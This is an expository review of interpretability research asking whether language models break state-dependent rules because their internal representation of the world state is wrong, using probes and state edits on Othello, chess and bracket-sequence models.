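# Do internal state representations explain when language models keep or break rules?

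## What it means for a rule to break because the state was lost

Companies and researchers now run large language models as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps by moving files, calling other software or playing a game. These agents usually have rules to follow. Some rules concern only the output, such as a limit of 200 words. Others depend on the situation when the agent acts. For example, an agent that must never touch a locked file can reliably keep that rule only if its computation registers which files are locked at that moment.

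The *world state* is the set of facts that determine what a rule allows at a given moment. The rule, or *constraint*, is a condition that an output must satisfy, given that state or the instructions. The state need not be physical. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) uses a number-guessing game in which the model answers each guess with "higher" or "lower". The model's answers stay consistent only if it tracks the range of numbers still possible.

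When a model breaks a rule that depends on the state, it may have lost track of the state, or it may have tracked the state correctly and broken the rule anyway. A better memory would help only in the first case, and a monitor that looks for a wrong internal state would miss the second. Experiments are needed to determine how much rule-breaking is due to a faulty internal state.

### One wrong answer, four possible causes

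Take three boxes, A, B and C, and one rule: a box may hold only one object. An apple lies in A and a book in B. The apple moves to C. The model must now place a pen, and it answers C. The only legal answer was A. (The example is a miniature of the box task that Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used to study how models follow objects through a series of changes.)

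We cannot tell from the answer alone what went wrong. It could be a *state failure*, a violation that occurs because the model's internal state is wrong. In that case, the model never registered the move, so its internal state still has the apple in A. According to that state, A and B are full and C is the only free box, so the model applied the rule correctly but to an outdated arrangement.

The error could be an *application failure*, in which the internal state correctly has the apple in C but the model uses that state incorrectly to work out which boxes are permitted. Perhaps the model learned a shortcut in training, such as naming the last box mentioned in the text, which often gives legal answers but fails in this story.

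In a *priority failure*, the model can state both the rule and the relevant facts, but something else, such as the user's earlier request to keep the pen with the apple, has more influence on its output. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports an actual case in long dialogues, where models told to play a character slipped back into a generic assistant's voice although they still remembered the character.

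The last case is *missing information*. Someone moved the apple, but the text never mentioned it, so C was the correct answer given what the model was told.

Missing information and state failure look the same inside the model, because in both cases it represents the apple as still in A. We can tell them apart only by checking whether the prompt contained the needed information. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built an agent task where this check is always possible. Background events announce which file's lock has flipped but never the new value, and a simple program can recover every lock's state exactly by replaying the visible history. Missing information therefore can't explain a model's errors about the locks. The distinction between application and priority failures is less clear because it depends on what the model can state when asked. A model may answer a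 question about the apple correctly without having used that answer when placing the pen.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running list of this kind, the *residual stream*, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result, so the stream at any layer is the sum of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A *state representation* is a pattern in the activations from which one can read the world state.

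To look for such a pattern, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property. In the box example, they would run the model on thousands of short stories, save the residual stream just before each answer, and label it with the apple's true box. They would then train the probe on some of the stories and test it on the rest. A *linear probe* scores each box using only a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned for that box, and predicts the box with the highest score.

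A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a well-known feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it.

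Researchers often evaluate probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In their work on illegal moves in the board game Othello, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026, *From States to Dynamics*) note that AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

Even if a probe finds the apple's box almost every time, the model may not use that information to place the pen. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes the availability of information in the activations from its causal use by the model. Barez and colleagues give three reasons why a probe can succeed when the model does not use the information. The probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the apple's location, such as the last box named in the text. The activations may encode the location, but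 only as a leftover from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Or the probe may be flexible enough to produce the right answer from activations that do not encode the location.

Jin and Rinard (2024) argue in *Latent Causal Probing* that a probe's accuracy mixes what the model encodes with what the probe has learned, because the probe is trained on correct answers. One control is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the original score is little evidence of what the model encodes. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the probe may be too weak. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), an earlier review, found that researchers had drawn conclusions from both high and low scores, and that some of these conclusions were better founded than others.

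To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene. A *state edit* changes the activations so that they encode a different world state, and the researcher checks whether the output changes to match. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Suppose the apple has moved to C in the first story but stayed in A in the second. The researcher copies the part of the activations that encodes the apple's location from the first run into the second. The free box in the second story is C, but if the apple were in C, the free box would be A. If the model's answer changes from C to A after the patch, the model uses that part of its activations.

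A related method, amnesic probing, erases the information. With *h* for the activations and *w* for the probe's list of weights, it replaces *h* by

*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which removes exactly the component that the probe reads. If the pen answers then get worse, the model probably relied on it, though an imprecise erasure can also damage neighbouring information. If nothing changes, the conclusion is weaker still. Barez and colleagues warn that behaviour may survive because the model holds the same information in a second place or reaches its answer by another route.

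Beckmann and Queloz go further. Following recent philosophical work, they count a pattern as a representation only if it has a causal role. The bridge feature meets that standard, since forcing it to ten times its usual maximum made the model write that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Decoded states do not always meet it. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) found that in most of the chess models it examined, the board that a probe could extract had no causal role in the next move.

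### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis under test is that models break state-dependent rules mainly because their internal state is wrong. Song and Cai (2026) state it most plainly in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, where they write that a failing agent is "acting from a corrupted world". Their agents kept a written record of the world, which a separate model call updated after each action, and a simulator held the true state for comparison. Song and Cai noted when the record's agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window of steps, first fell below one half, and when the agent first took an invalid action. Across three environments and two models, the drop in agreement came first in 71 to 78 percent of the collapsed runs, typically two steps before the invalid action. The invalid action came first in at most 3 percent, and in the remaining runs both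 occurred at the same step.

The hypothesis predicts this ordering. But the evidence is from a written record, not activations, and the counts cover only collapsed runs near the point of sudden failure in which both kinds of error occurred. They exclude violations by an agent whose record was intact. The ordering also doesn't show that the earlier error caused the later one.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the hypothesis to interpret behaviour alone. It compares language models playing a game described in ordinary prose with agents trained directly on the game's explicit state. The trained agents won about 79 percent of games and the language models 11 percent. The invalid moves are consistent with unstable state tracking, as Alaswad and colleagues suggest, but a failure to apply the rules would also produce invalid moves. The trained agents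 also benefited from training on the game, not only from access to its state.

*Debugging code world models* (2026) shows that errors that look like a gradual loss of state can have another cause. Its models had to follow a long series of rearrangements of variables, and their accuracy fell sharply as the series grew. Most of the failures came from writing down wrong operations. When the models were given the correct operation at each step, they carried the state reliably for hundreds of steps, helped by traces that spelled out the full state at every step.

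The model may also have had no running state to lose. Tang and colleagues found that the models they studied gather the relevant facts once the question arrives, rather than keeping an updated representation of all the boxes as the story unfolds. An error would then occur when the model gathers those facts.

Researchers can help tell these accounts apart by testing whether the decoded state is wrong when the model breaks the rule, whether editing the state changes the output, and whether supplying the state in the prompt corrects the behaviour.

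| Cause of the violation | Wrong decoded state at the violation? | Does editing the state to match the truth help? | Does supplying the state help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model reads it |
| Application failure | No | No, the state is already right | Little |
| Priority failure | No | No, the state is already right | Little; removing the competing demand helps |
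| Missing information | Wrong about the world, right about the prompt | Yes | Yes |

Each test can mislead on its own. A wrong state and a violation may occur together because something else causes both. A successful edit proves that the state can affect the output, but nearly all of the model's actual violations could still occur with the state intact. Supplying the state also lengthens the prompt and may remind the model of the rule, or the model may ignore the supplied state. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced their agents' own reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock and location, and the table did not provide the same benefit. This is evidence against the view that state failure alone explains the results on their task, although the result would be the same if the agents had ignored the table.

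### What share of violations a wrong state explains

Even if all three tests come out in favour of the hypothesis, they leave open how much of the rule-breaking it covers. A natural measure is

share attributable to state error = 1 − P(violation | state right) / P(violation).

The numerator is the violation rate among moves with a correct state, and the denominator is the violation rate among all moves. The share is zero if the two rates are equal, because state errors then add nothing to the violation rate, and one if violations never occur with a correct state.

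Suppose a model makes 1,000 moves. The decoded state is wrong for 100 of them, and 20 of those break the rule. It is right for the other 900, and 30 of those break the rule. The risk of a violation is 20 percent with a wrong state and 3.3 percent with a right one, so it is six times as high when the state is wrong. The overall violation rate is 5 percent, so state error accounts for only a third of the violations (1 − 3.3/5). Correct states are so much more common that they produce most of the violations even at the lower risk. The one-third share is smaller than the 20 out of 50 violations that coincide with a wrong state, because about three of those 20 would have happened anyway at the 3.3 percent risk.

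Epidemiologists call this quantity the population attributable fraction, the proportion of cases of a disease that would not have occurred without some exposure. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* (Talbot, Mésidor and colleagues, 2026) defines it using the rate that would have occurred if nobody had been exposed. The formula above instead uses the rate observed among the unexposed, which here are the moves with a correct state. This substitution is valid only if nothing else causes both the state errors and the violations.

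Sheer difficulty is the likeliest culprit. The same invented totals could arise like this:

| | Wrong state | Right state |
|---|---|---|
| Hard moves | 80 moves, 20 violations | 120 moves, 30 violations |
| Easy moves | 20 moves, no violations | 780 moves, no violations |

The violation rate is 25 percent for hard moves and zero for easy moves, whether the state is right or wrong. Correcting every state would therefore prevent no violations, but the formula still returns one third. The distortion is milder in a hypothetical population from *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), where physically inactive people have more hypertension and also fall ill more often for other reasons. Hypertension causes 20 percent of the disease in that population, but the simple formula gives about 27 percent when applied to the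 paper's figures.

Probe errors also distort the share, because the formula sorts moves by the decoded state. Random errors mix the two groups and lower the share, while errors concentrated in hard positions, where rules also break more often, can raise it. Comparing moves of similar difficulty removes part of the distortion. A more direct method is to edit the state in the moves where it is wrong so that it is correct, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many of the violations disappear.

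## How game-trained models represent the board, and what editing it does

To tell a state failure from an application failure, researchers need to know the true state at each step and every output the rule allows. Ordinary text seldom provides either. In a board game, a short program can replay the moves, reconstruct the exact position and list the legal moves. It can also list the moves that would be legal if one piece were missing or had a different colour, so researchers can predict how a successful state edit should change the output.

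Much of this research uses Othello, a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board. Two black and two white discs start on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Each move places a disc on an empty square and must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs flip to the player's colour. A player with no such move passes, and when neither can move, the one with more discs wins. Filled squares never become empty again, so the list of moves directly shows which squares hold a disc. The colours are harder to track because a disc can flip many times in a game.

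### From prompts to probes

The first tests looked only at a model's predictions. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on the moves of 200,000 chess games. Each move was written as a starting square and a destination, so f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5, and the model never saw a board. To test what it had tracked, the researchers gave it the first part of a game followed by a starting square, and checked which destination it predicted. Suppose a white bishop stands on f1, a white pawn stands on g2, and the model is given f1. If it predicts g1, it has probably not registered that the piece is a bishop, since bishops move diagonally. If it predicts g2, it has probably lost track of the pawn.

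The predicted destination was legal in 97.7 percent of positions for the piece that the player moved next. A second version of the model was trained on some moves labelled with the type of piece, which let the researchers ask it where a knight or a bishop stood. For pieces other than the one about to move, this version gave a correct location 99.6 percent of the time but a legal destination only 93.1 percent. Some of the illegal destinations may have come from misapplying the rules to a piece that the model had located correctly. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because a legal destination also depends on where the other pieces stand.

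Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, examined the activations of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer they trained on 20 million Othello games in which both players chose random legal moves. Its input was again only the list of moves. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because when they trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02 percent.

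They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares at every layer. Small neural networks with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 percent on an untrained model. The trained model's activations seemed to encode the board, but in a form that linear probes could not decode accurately.

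The trouble turned out to be the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). For a square *s*, their probe computes

scores = *W*ₛ *h*,

where *h* is the residual stream at one layer (512 numbers in Othello-GPT) and *W*ₛ has three rows of 512 weights, one each for mine, yours and empty. Together, 64 such probes read the whole board. With the new labels, linear probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with about 75 percent for black and white.

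Othello's rules are the same for both players, so predicting legal moves depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. A direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one move and usually to white on the next. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its weights each time the player changes, but its weights are fixed. On average about half of the squares are empty, so a probe that found the empty squares and guessed the colours of the discs would score roughly 75 percent.

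The earlier figure of 99.6 percent came from a model trained on random games, and the same technique had worked poorly on an Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024) suspected that the human dataset had been too small, and in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* trained models on 16 million human chess games. Each chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly in a 16-layer model and 99.1 percent in an 8-layer one, compared with about 75 percent in untrained models.

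Several language model architectures, not just one small one, can learn legal Othello moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on random Othello games. All seven predicted illegal next moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to about 3 to 6 percent.

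### What 99 percent per square means

A board has 64 squares, so a small error rate per square adds up. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 99.2 percent accuracy on each square would decode the whole board correctly with probability 0.992⁶⁴, or about 60 percent. Karvonen's 99.6 percent would give 77 percent, and 99.1 percent would give 56 percent.

But a probe's errors on different squares are unlikely to be independent. Li and colleagues found that their Othello probes were less accurate on squares that had just changed state, and on squares that had stayed the same for a long time. A single Othello move can flip several discs, so it can make several squares hard to decode at once. In chess, a probe that misses a move will tend to get two squares wrong, the one the piece left and the one it reached.

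A short calculation shows how much this clustering matters. At 99.2 percent accuracy, the average number of wrong squares per board is 64 × 0.008, or about 0.51, however the errors are spread. If the boards that contain any error have *k* wrong squares on average, then

share of fully correct boards = 1 − 0.51/*k*.

The share of fully correct boards is 49 percent if each faulty board has one wrong square, 74 percent if each has two and 87 percent if each has four. If errors are independent, faulty boards have about 1.3 wrong squares on average (*k* ≈ 1.3), and the share is about 60 percent. If errors cluster, the share is higher, and researchers have to count whole boards to find out how much higher.

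Whole-board accuracy is also stricter than the rule requires, since whether an Othello move is legal depends only on the lines through its square. Li and colleagues edited the representation of each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred move changed. In the model trained on random games, the squares that strongly affected this probability were almost always the ones that made the move legal.

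Othello-GPT's error rates confirm that most decoding errors do no harm. Nanda and colleagues' best probe was wrong on 0.4 percent of squares. At least 0.4 percent of boards must therefore have contained an error, and the share would be that low only if every faulty board had all 64 squares wrong. Even this minimum is 40 times the rate at which the model's first choice is illegal. So at least 39 out of 40 boards with a decoding error must go with a legal move, either because the wrong squares did not matter for that move or because the probe misread a board that the model had right. A study that counts the state as wrong whenever any square is wrong will mix a few harmful errors with many harmless ones.

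### Editing the board

To test whether the model uses the decoded board, researchers edit it and look at the predicted moves. With a linear probe, the procedure for one Othello position goes like this:

1. Run the model on a partial game and record its predictions for the next move.
2. Pick a square, say E6, that holds an opponent's disc. Use the rules to list the moves that would be legal if the disc belonged to the player about to move. Call the number of such moves *N*.
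3. Run the model on the same partial game again, but add the probe's "mine" direction for E6 to the residual stream at the last token: *h*′ = *h* + α *w* / ‖*w*‖. Here *w* is the row of weights for "E6 is mine" and α sets the strength of the edit. Nanda and colleagues did this at every layer.
4. Compare the model's *N* most probable moves with the *N* legal moves on the edited board. Count the illegal moves in the model's list and the legal ones missing from it.

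Both lists have *N* moves, so every illegal move in the model's list displaces a legal one and adds two errors to the count. Without an edit, the model's predictions average about 2.7 errors when judged against the altered board. An average of 0.1 after the edit means that at least 95 percent of the positions had no errors.

Li and colleagues had only nonlinear probes, which gave them no fixed direction to add to the activations. Instead, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the edited board. They had to repeat this at each later layer because the next layer partly restored the original disc.

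In chess, the usual edit deletes a piece. Karvonen let the model choose a move, found the piece it was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. If White's pawn on c2 was about to advance, the edit removed "my pawn" from c2. The model then produced five new moves from the unchanged game record, and Karvonen counted how many would be legal without the deleted piece. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) made similar deletions in a 12-layer chess model but measured how much probability the model gave to legal continuations. They also tried edits based on sparse autoencoders.

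| Study and edit | Measure, on the edited board | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, flip a disc | Errors per position | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flip a disc | Errors per position | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erase a disc | Errors per position | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Karvonen, delete a piece (16 layers) | Legal moves | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| Karvonen, delete a piece (8 layers) | Legal moves | 41.0% | 90.4% |
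| Davis and colleagues, delete a piece, linear probe | Probability on legal moves | 41.0% | 88.8% |
| Davis and colleagues, delete a piece, sparse autoencoder | Probability on legal moves | 41.0% | About 41% |

Li and colleagues also edited 1,000 positions into boards that no legal game can reach. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model can't have been relying on similar positions from its training data.

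Davis and colleagues compared their edits with random vectors of the same length, because any large disturbance might change a model's moves. The random vectors left the model's first choice unchanged in 98.75 percent of cases, whereas the probe's vectors changed it nearly every time. In one example, Black had answered White's e-pawn with a pawn on d5, and the model put 76 percent of its probability on capturing the d5 pawn. They then edited the model's representation of the black pawns so that one stood directly in front of White's e-pawn and none stood where it could capture. After the edit, the model put 76 percent on moving White's d-pawn instead.

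The sparse autoencoders' 41 percent is a negligible improvement on the unedited baseline, which also rounds to 41 percent. Deleting the piece that the model was about to move makes its most likely move illegal, but the model had already assigned 41 percent of its probability to other legal moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that autoencoder features recover the board less completely than linear probes do. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the features scored 0.85 in chess and the probes 0.98, while in Othello the scores were 0.95 and 0.99. Davis and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders do worse because their training does not require a feature to match one piece on one square.

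The successful edits show that a wrong internal board is enough to cause illegal moves. The game record stays the same, so a model that follows the edited board can break the rules on the real one. In Karvonen's larger model, the edits reduced the share of moves that were legal on the real board from 99.9 to 85.4 percent. But the researchers introduced these errors themselves, so the drop doesn't measure how often a wrong internal board causes ordinary illegal moves. Not every chess model responds this way, either. Balogh and Jelasity found no causal role for the decoded board in most of their models.

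### How the model stores the board

The 64 linear probes contain 192 separate directions, three for each square, and nothing in them connects "E6 is mine" with "E7 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has this connection built in. It learns one vector *r* for each square, one vector *f* for each of the three states, and a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix *B*. The score for square *s* in state *c* is

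*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀.

One probe uses the same three state vectors for every square. It reached 99 percent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. The state vectors needed only two dimensions, one that separates empty from filled squares and one that separates "mine" from "yours".

Lee and colleagues edited a square by replacing its old state vector with a new one and mapping the change back to the activations. Errors were close to zero on 1,000 test positions, even when they changed several squares together. Ordinary linear edits worked equally well. But they searched over edit strengths separately for each position, so a single fixed strength would probably do worse.

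Davis and colleagues tested whether their chess model encodes the position itself or only the moves that led to it. Activations for different move sequences that end in the same position were more alike than activations for unrelated games, and the difference grew with depth. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for a second copy of the board. A linear probe at layer 5 was 99.4 percent accurate. After the researchers erased that probe's directions, a new probe reached only 33 percent, the chance level for three equally likely states. So at that layer, a linear edit does not have to compete with a second copy that another linear probe could read.

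A model may also have to represent more than one possible board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained models on mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same list of moves can lead to two different boards. Editing one game's board with probes trained on the other game worked almost as well as using probes trained on the same game, so the model largely uses the same directions for both.

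Chawla and colleagues then added a direction for the variant's identity at layer 5, using board positions reachable under both sets of rules. The predictions shifted towards moves that are legal in the variant, but the variant's board could be decoded about as accurately as before. The model seems to represent both boards and to select separately which one determines its move. Selecting the wrong one would be an application failure, because the right board is represented but the output follows the other.

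The result was different for a variant in which trapped discs disappear and a move need only touch one of the player's own discs. Long sequences that are legal in both this game and ordinary Othello almost never occur in training. On such sequences, the probe for ordinary Othello was about 99 percent accurate. The variant's probe worked well on typical games of the variant, but was only about 67 percent accurate on these sequences. Steering the model towards the variant in an early layer raised that accuracy to 77 percent. A probe's accuracy on typical games is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on unusual ones, where rule violations may be more common.

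### Edits that fail

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin describes an edit to the model's activations that flipped the corner disc on A1. The flip did not affect which moves were legal, but the model then gave B4, a legal move, a low probability. The probes showed that the directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit had also flipped B2, which made B4 illegal on the board that the activations now encoded. The model was applying the rules correctly to that board, although its prediction was wrong for the intended one. Karvonen saw a similar side effect in chess, where deleting one pawn made the other pawns less distinct.

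Because of this overlap, Baldwin considered it infeasible to flip ten or more discs by adding directions one at a time. An alternative was to run the probe backwards. Baldwin specified the desired state of every square, computed activations that would produce it, and overwrote the whole residual stream with them. Even after this drastic replacement, the model usually separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. Across about 28,000 tests, the method worked best after layers 4 and 5, although probe accuracy peaked at layer 6. The best layer for reading the board was therefore not the best one for changing it. (Cao and colleagues chose layer 5 for their study of rule violations because their probes were highly accurate there.)

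In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found that probes decoded the board with 99.5 percent accuracy from the last two layers of an eight-layer Othello model, but editing the board representation there had no effect on the next move. Edits worked mostly in the middle layers. The model has probably already used the board by the last layers, so the probe decodes information that no longer affects the move. Edits also failed in a one-layer model, although it made legal moves about 95 percent of the time and a linear probe could partly decode the board from it. That failure is less surprising because there was no later layer to use the edited board.

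Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits lost much of their effect late in the game, and suggested that the model might then rely on simpler statistics. Nanda and colleagues found evidence for such shortcuts. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did, and this became more common as the board filled up. But Nanda and colleagues' edits, which changed every layer, left only 0.11 errors per position even in late games. The model may have several ways to find legal moves, and editing the board can still affect its predictions when it also uses the others.

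Baldwin's clearest failure was in editing a model's preference for one corner of the board, rather than the discs. Baldwin trained the model on games whose players preferred one corner, and a probe could identify the preferred corner with 99 percent accuracy. Yet no edit could fully reverse the model's preference, and stronger edits made it give similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not. A probe on a model trained without such games reached 93 percent, so most of the first probe's accuracy could have come from the arrangement of the discs alone.

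### Decodable depth in bracket sequences

In Othello and chess, the model usually needs the decoded board. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a task where the model did not need the most obvious description of the state. They trained small transformers on nested brackets of at least 20 types, where a closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. After "([{", for instance, the only legal closing bracket is "}".

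One way to describe the state is by its depth, the number of brackets currently open, which is three in this example. On four harder versions of the task, a linear probe accounted for 71 to 89 percent of the variation in depth. Sharma and colleagues then erased the probe's direction from the residual stream, as in amnesic probing, but this did not reduce accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners.

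They also intervened on attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one in a transformer layer. In the second of the model's two layers, each closing position directed about 98 percent of its attention to the opening bracket it had to match. Blocking that link reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4 points. Activation patching, which copies activations from a correct run into a faulty one, restored the right answer only when applied after this attention step.

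Much of the contrast between brackets and Othello comes from their rules. To choose the right closing bracket, a model needs the type of the last open bracket, which the number of open brackets (the depth) does not determine. A researcher who took depth to be the relevant state would have found it in the activations, but a monitor that checked it for errors would have tracked the wrong variable. In Othello, the discs do determine which moves are legal, and editing the model's representation of them changes its predictions.

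The models in the bracket study were tiny, with two layers and one attention unit per layer. One training run produced a model that did the matching in its first layer instead. The erasures also don't prove that the model never uses the decoded information. When Sharma and colleagues removed directions found by their probes from only the vectors that determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by at least 78 percentage points.

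## How legality is computed from the board, and whether a violation shows inside

A model that represents the board correctly must still compute which moves are legal. Chawla and colleagues separate these two tasks by defining a game with two rules. The update rule *U* takes a board and a move and gives the next board, and the validation rule *V* takes a board and gives the set of legal moves. An error in the model's version of *U* causes a state failure, while an error in its version of *V* on a correct board causes an application failure.

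In Othello, a legal move can trap discs in any of eight directions, and the trapped line can be one to six discs long. Each choice of square, direction and length gives one pattern that makes a move legal, and the 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns in total. A conventional program would check them with a short loop, but a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point about *U*, that a transformer updating the board one move at a time would need as many layers as the game has moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

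### Many small rules

Othello-GPT seems to rely on many rules of thumb, each covering only a few squares. Most of the evidence comes from single neurons. A neuron combines values from the residual stream into one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites an example from earlier work, a neuron in layer 1 (the layers run from 0 to 7). The neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and both B4 and C4 are filled. The opponent here is the player who just played A4. The rule is often right because the disc on A4 will often have trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4.

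But the rule doesn't depend on who held B4 and C4. If A4 was legal only because it trapped discs in its own column, nothing on B4 or C4 flipped, yet the neuron still pushes both squares towards "opponent's". Unless other neurons outweigh it, the model represents the board incorrectly.

Whether a square is filled is easier to compute than the colour of its disc. Nanda and colleagues could distinguish filled from empty squares with 98.9 percent accuracy using the activations right after the first layer's attention step. They also found directions in the activations that represent which discs the last move flipped. When they subtracted this direction for one flipped disc, the model's predictions shifted towards those that fit a board where the disc had not been flipped. Errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49 per position.

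Cao and colleagues tested the flipping rule by comparing two legal moves from the same position, one that flipped a particular disc and one that didn't. Over 1,000 such pairs, the probe's score for the disc's owner differed by 14 logits on average, which is a factor of about a million in the odds. The model's version of *U* therefore works well, at least for single flips.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons* fitted a decision tree to each neuron to find the ones that follow rules. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately after the well-explained neurons were replaced with the outputs of their trees. Replacing the same neurons with their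 average activations reduced accuracy sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. This fits a rough division in which layers 0 to 4 build a representation of the board and layers 5 and 6 work out the legal moves.

The account is incomplete, since more than half of the neurons in layer 5 did not fit a short rule. Trees for single neurons also miss mechanisms that involve many parts of the network. For example, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones.

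### How a small rule fails on a correct board

A move can be legal for several reasons, and different neurons respond to different ones. For example, C1 is legal along a diagonal if it is empty, D2 holds an opponent's disc and E3 holds the player's own. The same square might also be legal along its row.

The researchers used their trees to pick out the neurons for one pattern and set those neurons to zero. They then compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with control positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the controls. The two groups differed less for squares next to the centre, which seem to share more neurons.

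This is close to an artificial application failure. The discs that make the move legal are still on the board, and the model probably still represents them, but it has lost the rule that connects them to the move. A similar failure could occur naturally if the model learned only a weak rule, or no rule, for a rare pattern.

However, giving a legal move too little probability does not break a rule. With the neurons removed, Othello-GPT still ranked every legal move above every illegal one in 99.4 percent of the test positions, down from 99.996 percent. The model spreads its probability about evenly over the legal moves and gives the illegal ones almost none, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them.

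A violation requires an error in the other direction, where a rule of thumb promotes an illegal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that, because most empty squares are legal late in the game, the model may combine emptiness with a simple cue, such as whether the player's own discs surround the square. This shortcut would usually work, but it would fail on an empty square with no opponent's discs to trap, even if the model represented every disc correctly.

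If the model's knowledge of the rules is a patchwork, it should make more mistakes where it had less training. Li and colleagues trained one model on random games and another on championship games, which cover a narrower range of positions. The championship model's preferred move was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the random-game model. This fits the prediction, but the championship model may also have represented the board less accurately, so the result doesn't show whether the errors came from tracking the board or from computing legal moves from it.

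### How often Othello-GPT breaks the rules, and which ones

Cao and colleagues divide illegal Othello moves into three classes:

- **R1, occupied square.** The move places a disc on a square that already holds one.
- **R2, no flanking.** The square is empty, but the move traps none of the opponent's discs.
- **R3, wrong turn.** The move would be legal if it were the other player's turn. Strictly, this is a special case of R2.

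They let Othello-GPT play 1,000 games against itself, drawing each move at random according to the model's probabilities. Their headline figure is that the probability of an illegal move stays low but rises through the game and reaches 7.1 percent by move 58. The main text presents this as the risk at a single move. According to the appendix, it is cumulative. If *p*(*t*) is the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves at move *t*, the plotted quantity is

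1 − (1 − *p*(1)) (1 − *p*(2)) … (1 − *p*(*t*)),

the chance of at least one illegal move so far. The risk at any one move is much smaller.

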